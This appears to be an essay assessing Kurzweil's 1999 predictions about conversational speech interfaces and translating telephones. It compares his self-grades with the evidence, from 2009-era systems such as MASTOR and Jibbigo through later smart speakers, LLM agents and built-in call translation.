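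His readers disagreed about whether the prediction had come true. One thought he had overlooked better evidence for it, since Kurzweil had written about routine business and almost every large company already answered its phone with speech recognition. Another replied that those systems did not understand natural language and only matched rigidly defined responses. A third graded the whole prediction false, partly because his local cinema's phone line got the names of towns and films wrong even when choosing from a short list.

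Readers also doubted that Siri was widely used. They pointed out that fewer than half of teenagers had a smartphone, that iPhones made up 30 to 45 per cent of the smartphone market in early 2012, and that many iPhones could not run Siri. If half the population had smartphones and 45 per cent of those were iPhones, fewer than one person in four could have had Siri. One reader guessed that only 5 to 10 per cent of the people he knew with Siri used it every day.

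The reader who objected to the phone lines had the stronger argument. Kurzweil's definition includes natural language understanding, and a list of 4,000 permitted answers is a very limited form of it. The phone lines show that the forecast was right about narrowness and, where they were well designed, about precision, but not about ubiquity, unless a grader ignores the language understanding half of the definition.

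Kurzweil marked as "correct" his prediction that blind people could talk to their reading and navigation devices. His main example was his own company's K-NFB Reader Mobile, which reads print aloud and uses GPS to give directions. He wrote that voice commands could operate it and linked to the user guide for a Nokia phone. His other examples don't support the prediction. Voice Control on the iPhone neither read nor navigated, and the tracking devices he mentioned let the wearer talk to another person rather than to the device. Still, he didn't predict how many devices would accept speech, so the Reader alone could satisfy the prediction.

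Kurzweil predicted that doctors would routinely consult knowledge systems, generally through two-way conversation. He later graded this "partially correct" and cited medical databases with close to 20 million records, several thousand health apps, and Nuance's products for dictation and search. Doctors did use such databases, but he gave no example of a system that held a spoken conversation with a doctor, which was the distinctive part of the forecast.

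"Synthetic voices sound fully human" also received "partially correct". The better speech engines of the time joined short pieces from many recordings of one speaker. Kurzweil found the results remarkably natural for a few sentences but not over longer passages. One likely reason is that these engines set the intonation sentence by sentence, without using the meaning of the whole passage. The claim was false for 2009 because it said "fully" human.

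### From smart speakers to agents

Amazon's Echo, a speaker that responds to the name Alexa, went on sale in 2014 and made talking to a computer common at home. It had no keyboard or screen, so people had to speak to it. They mostly asked for simple things like music, timers and the weather. Developers still defined the tasks in advance and supplied sample phrases for each, much as the builders of automated phone systems had done.

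Large language models removed most of that handwork. A developer can now give the model a short description of a booking function and the fields it needs, here the origin, destination and date. The model reads the transcript of what the user said, however it was worded, and produces a request with those fields filled in. Ordinary software runs the request against the database and returns the result, which the model puts into a sentence. The model can also handle "the same as last week" if it has access to earlier bookings. The confirmation question is still useful because the model can fill a field with a plausible but wrong guess, and a fluent reply gives the user no warning of the mistake.

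Spoken conversation with these models became widely available when OpenAI added it to ChatGPT in 2023. The first version linked a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser. Later models take in and produce sound directly, which shortens pauses, preserves tone of voice and makes it easier to interrupt. Synthetic speech improved at the same time, and the best voices can now pass for human well beyond a few sentences.

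Kurzweil also expected assistants to conduct transactions, and they have begun to do so. Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026) that OpenAI had opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and can start these tasks without a new request. They can do much more than the narrow systems Kurzweil forecast. But a purchase that an agent makes after a typed message, or without any message, does not support his prediction that people would talk to computers.

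User totals do not show how much of this is speech, because a person counts as one user whether they type or talk to an assistant. People probably type and read a lot, because listening to a long answer loses more time than speaking the request saves. Speaking a 20-word request at 100 words a minute takes 12 seconds, and typing it at 40 words a minute takes 30, so speech saves 18 seconds. Hearing a 300-word answer at 150 words a minute takes two minutes, while reading it at 240 takes 75 seconds, so listening loses 45. A reader can also skip to the useful line. Full conversation suits short answers and people whose hands or eyes are busy, or who cannot see the screen. For longer answers, speaking the question and reading the reply is fastest.

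Animated faces never became a normal part of dealing with a business. Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT all attracted users with only voice or text. Some companies are still trying animated faces. In 2025, xAI added animated characters to its chatbot Grok, but presented them as companions rather than as clerks who take reservations.

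## Telephones would translate between languages

Kurzweil's third prediction was that telephones would combine speech recognition with translation by 2009. A person would speak English into the phone, a Japanese friend would hear Japanese, and the friend's reply would come back in English. He wrote that this would be a routine capability of personal computers, which would also serve as phones, and that it would be "commonly used for many language pairs". The listening machines he predicted for deaf people would also translate speech in real time, so hearing people would commonly use them too.

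Kurzweil had given an earlier date in his 1990 book, *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, where he expected translating telephones in the early 2000s. In his imagined look back at the 1990s, he placed the first demonstrations of effective ones late in that decade, before any routine service. Researchers gave a demonstration sooner, in January 1993, when laboratories in Japan, Germany and the United States held translated calls in Japanese, German and English, though only about registering for a conference. In 1999, it was still uncertain when ordinary people could make such calls about anything they liked.

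### Why errors build up

Speech translators of the period worked as a cascade of three steps. If an English speaker said "I ate sushi in Osaka", a recogniser turned the sound into a written sentence, a translation program turned that sentence into Japanese, and the system then spoke the result.

The usual translation program of the 2000s was statistical. Developers gave it millions of sentences with human translations, and it counted which phrases in one language corresponded to which in the other. For a recognised sentence f, it looked for the translation e that maximised

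P(f | e) × P(e).

This has the same form as the recogniser's rule. The first factor comes from the phrase counts, and the second comes from a language model for Japanese. The program also has to reorder the phrases, because a Japanese sentence normally ends with its verb, so "I ate sushi in Osaka" becomes roughly "I Osaka in sushi ate". A speech synthesiser then reads the result aloud.

Each step treats the previous step's output as correct. If the recogniser mistakenly writes "I hate sushi in Osaka", the translator can produce a fluent Japanese sentence about hating sushi, and the listener has no reason to doubt it.

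If the recogniser gets 85 per cent of sentences right enough to use, and the translator handles 80 per cent of those acceptably, then 68 per cent of all sentences (0.85 × 0.80) are translated acceptably. An exchange works only if both the question and its answer are translated acceptably, which at these rates happens 46 per cent of the time.

The assumed 85 per cent is generous if it means every word is right. For research systems tested on Chinese and English speech, Paul (2009), in *IWSLT 2009 Overview*, gave word accuracies of roughly 76 to 92 per cent, but whole-sentence accuracies of only about 29 to 58 per cent. If errors are independent, a system that gets 92 per cent of words right will get a ten-word sentence entirely right 43 per cent of the time. Many of the imperfect sentences would still be usable, since a missing "the" rarely matters. Paul also pointed to a partial remedy, passing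 the translator several of the recogniser's candidate sentences instead of only the best one. The translator might then reject "I hate sushi in Osaka" as the less likely sentence.

Speech is harder to translate over the phone. Traditional telephone lines cut off the higher frequencies, which help to distinguish an "s" from an "f", and callers interrupt each other. Translation also adds a delay. If a question takes five seconds to say, two to process and five to play back in translation, the other person can begin to answer after 12 seconds. If the answer takes just as long, the exchange lasts 24 seconds, compared with ten in a shared language.

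Callers with phones at their ears also cannot check the text. On a screen, a speaker can see that the recogniser wrote "hate" and correct it. If speakers caught every recognition error this way, the share of sentences conveyed correctly in the example would rise from 68 to 80 per cent. They could not correct the remaining errors, which are in a language they can't read.

### What could translate speech in 2009

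Kurzweil cited IBM's MASTOR (Multilingual Automatic Speech-to-Speech Translator) as proof that the technology was available on personal computers. It had grown out of a system for making air travel reservations. According to Speech Technology's *U.S. Forces in Iraq Use IBM Speech Translation Technology*, the US military would initially put it on 35 ruggedised laptops because it was short of military linguists. InternetNews' *How to Say ‘Don’t Shoot’ in Iraq* gives its vocabulary as more than 50,000 words in English and 100,000 in Iraqi Arabic. MASTOR also translated between English and both Modern Standard Arabic and Mandarin. It was a real advance over the commercial products of the time, which handled only fixed phrases.

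Nextgov's *Military works to bridge the language gap* (2006) describes a second round of MASTOR tests in Iraq, covering medical situations, psychological operations and the training of Iraqi security forces. Dawn's *US troops to test translation device* reported that IBM ruled out using it in combat and other situations that required split-second communication. StrategyPage's *Free Computers that Hear and Speak Arabic* (2007) says about 30 systems were operating in Iraq by April 2007, when IBM donated another 10,000 copies and a thousand laptops to run them. These figures don't show how often soldiers used the system.

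MASTOR was also one of five systems in TRANSTAC, a DARPA programme to develop translators for soldiers. Weiss (2008) lists the other developers as BBN, Carnegie Mellon University, Fluential and SRI. In July 2007, US Marines and Iraqi Arabic speakers tried out the prototypes indoors and outdoors in Maryland. NIST's *Evaluations Aim to Advance Translation Technology* (2007) says the testers measured speech recognition, translation, resistance to noise and performance on limited hardware.

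Sanders (2008) describes a score the testers used to measure whether a translation kept the meaning. It was based on content words, such as nouns and verbs, plus important quantifiers and prepositions. Judges marked each word as transferred, deleted or substituted. If "the doctor arrives tomorrow" was translated as "the doctor arrives today", two of the three content words would count as transferred, but a patient relying on the translation would come on the wrong day.

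The government restricted the detailed results of the 2007 tests, so readers cannot use them to judge how well the five systems worked. Later publications show progress, but not that the problem was solved. In 2009, SRI's developers reported in *Recent Advances in SRI's IraqComm Iraqi Arabic-English* that their system had gained 6 to 8 points in a year, in both directions, on BLEU, a score out of 100 for how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in human translations. BLEU does not measure how many exchanges succeeded. *Evaluation of Machine Translation Errors in English and Iraqi Arabic* (Condon, Parvaz and colleagues, 2010) examined about 100 translations into each language from four systems at two annual evaluations. The more mature versions made fewer errors, but the mix of error types had hardly changed.

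Consumers got their first products in 2009. Sakhr Software launched a spoken Arabic translator for BlackBerry phones and iPhones in June. Jibbigo, which translated between Spanish and English on the iPhone 3GS, followed in October. Its founder, Alex Waibel, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University and in Karlsruhe, had also worked on the 1993 calls.

Jibbigo was impressive for a phone app of its time. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reported that it had a vocabulary of about 40,000 words and ran on the phone without an internet connection, which travellers often couldn't get affordably abroad. Carnegie Mellon University's *How Do You Say...?* says the app particularly suited travellers and doctors, and that users spoke a sentence or two at a time. The phone then spoke the translation aloud. Jibbigo's developers, Eck, Lane and colleagues, explain that users could also read what the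 recogniser had written and type over a wrong word.

That design is for two people looking at the same phone. Jibbigo could not have joined a call because Apple did not let outside apps access call audio. MASTOR likewise put a laptop between people in the same place. Kurzweil describes Sakhr's product as a speech translator for phones, not as a service for translating calls. By the end of 2009, some telephones could translate, but none of the products he cites is shown to have translated a telephone conversation.

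### The grades

Kurzweil graded his prediction of translating telephones "essentially correct". He conceded that "as of June 2009, there were no translating telephones commercially available", but wrote that by December translation apps were among the most popular on BlackBerry, Symbian, iPhone and Android phones. Of the products he named, those with 2009 launch dates ran only on BlackBerry and Apple devices.

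Kurzweil's main defence was that he had predicted "commonly used", not ubiquitous. Long Now Foundation's *Is Kurzweil's Future Arriving?* noted that he cited smartphone apps that appeared at the end of 2009, while allowing that people could quibble over how common their use was. The distinction is fair, but "commonly used" still requires many users, and he gives no user total for any translator. His best evidence is that Jibbigo became the top iPhone app in Japan within days of its launch there, but that happened in 2010, and a chart position shows only that an app was briefly ahead of others.

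Kurzweil's prediction of "many language pairs" also fell short. The consumer products he dates to 2009 translated between English and Spanish and between English and Arabic. MASTOR added Mandarin for the military. Jibbigo's Japanese version, which matched the example in the book, came out in 2010. Much of the rest of his list was unfinished: a prototype from Fluential, a proof of concept from Novauris, translating glasses from NEC, and Google's plans to combine its voice recognition with its translation service. Google could already translate text from 51 languages into English and speak the result, but a person still had to supply the text.

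Kurzweil had much better evidence for the clause saying that the computer "also serves as her phone", which he graded correct. Skype, the internet calling service, had more than 500 million users, and nothing comparable existed for translation.

The grade for listening machines is harder to defend. Kurzweil marked as "correct" the claim that hearing people commonly used listening machines that translate. This was a higher grade than he gave the telephone, yet his only example was again Jibbigo. He credited it with five languages, three of which were added in 2010, and cited a favourable mention by Gizmodo from April 2010. Users also had to speak to Jibbigo a sentence or two at a time, so it did not follow a conversation or a lecture as a listening machine would.

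He was stricter about listening machines for deaf people, marking that prediction "partially correct" because their use was not yet "common". By the same standard, he should have graded the prediction about translating telephones no higher.

Armstrong's ten randomly chosen paragraphs did not include the translation predictions, and the summaries of his volunteers' work give totals without separate grades for them. Armstrong read Kurzweil's self-assessment after finishing his own assessment, and wrote in *Kurzweil's predictions* that Kurzweil had resolved nearly every ambiguous clause in his own favour. He suggested that Kurzweil might be bending the predictions, might have been misled by hindsight, or might have meant something other than what he wrote. The last is possible for translation, since Kurzweil may have thought of any phone that translates as a translating telephone, although his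 own example is a phone call with a friend.

Armstrong's two extra years would not have changed much. Google added a conversation mode to its Android translation app in January 2011, at first only for English and Spanish, and extended it to 14 languages that October. The added languages addressed the complaint about language pairs, but people still had to pass a phone back and forth.

### Translated calls after 2009

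Kurzweil's example became a commercial service in Japan in November 2012, when the mobile operator NTT Docomo began translating calls between Japanese and English, Mandarin or Korean. It soon added other languages. Callers heard a translation of the other person's words after a short pause and could also read it on the screen. The "essentially correct" grade allows a delay of a few years, so the service gives that grade some support. But this was one operator's service, and every language pair included Japanese.

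Jibbigo remained a tool for face-to-face conversation. A later free version covered more than 20 languages and dialects online and offered downloads for offline use, according to Speech Technology's *Jibbigo Launches Free Translator App*. Facebook bought the company in 2013.

In December 2014, Microsoft released a preview of Skype Translator, which translated calls between personal computers. It began with English and Spanish and supported ten spoken languages by April 2017, when Microsoft added Japanese. An English speaker and a Japanese friend could then talk through their computers and each hear a translation. Kurzweil had already cited Skype as proof that computers served as phones. Everything in his 1999 description except common use was in place by April 2017, more than seven years late.

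Translation had meanwhile moved to neural networks, as speech recognition had earlier. A neural translator processes the whole sentence before producing a translation, so it handles long-distance reordering, such as moving an English verb to the end in Japanese, better than a system that translates phrase by phrase. When Google introduced its neural system in 2016, it reported that human evaluators found an average of 60 per cent fewer errors than in its phrase-based system across several major language pairs.

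Later researchers tried to remove the cascade. A direct speech translation model is trained on speech in one language paired with the same content in another, and it produces translated speech without first producing a written transcript. This can preserve some of the speaker's voice and tone, and it avoids carrying an early wrong word through later steps. However, matching recordings in two languages are much scarcer than matching texts, so training data is harder to find. Google's first such model, Translatotron, translated Spanish speech into English in 2019 but was slightly less accurate than a cascade. By 2023 Meta's SeamlessM4T accepted speech in about 100 languages and could produce speech in about a third of them. Meta reported BLEU scores up to 23 per cent higher than those of cascades in speech-to-speech translation.

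The delay also shrank. In 2025 Google researchers put the typical delay of a live cascade at four to five seconds and that of their direct model at about two. The direct model starts speaking while the person is still talking, so the listener no longer has to wait through the whole sentence and then its translation. Google reported the result for English paired with Spanish, German, French, Italian and Portuguese. Translating Japanese into English quickly is harder because the Japanese verb comes last, so a translator that starts the English sentence early may have to guess it.

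Phone makers then built call translation into their ordinary calling apps. Samsung's Galaxy S24 offered it in 13 languages, including English and Japanese, from January 2024. Google's Pixel 10 followed in August 2025, translating between English and ten other languages in a voice that imitates the speaker's. Apple added spoken translation to iPhone calls in September 2025, at first for English, French, German, Portuguese and Spanish. Buyers of these phones no longer have to find a special service, which is close to what Kurzweil meant by a routine capability.

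Apple's AirPods began translating nearby speech in September 2025, and in December Google started testing a similar feature that works with any headphones and covers more than 70 languages. Unlike Jibbigo, both can translate continuously while another person talks, without that person having to speak into a device.

It is still unclear whether people commonly use call translation. The useful figure would be how many calls between people without a common language now use automatic translation, compared with how many rely on a human interpreter or a bilingual relative. Sales of phones with the feature don't measure its use, because most owners may never switch it on. Its share of all calls would also be a poor measure, since most people call friends, relatives and businesses with whom they already share a language.
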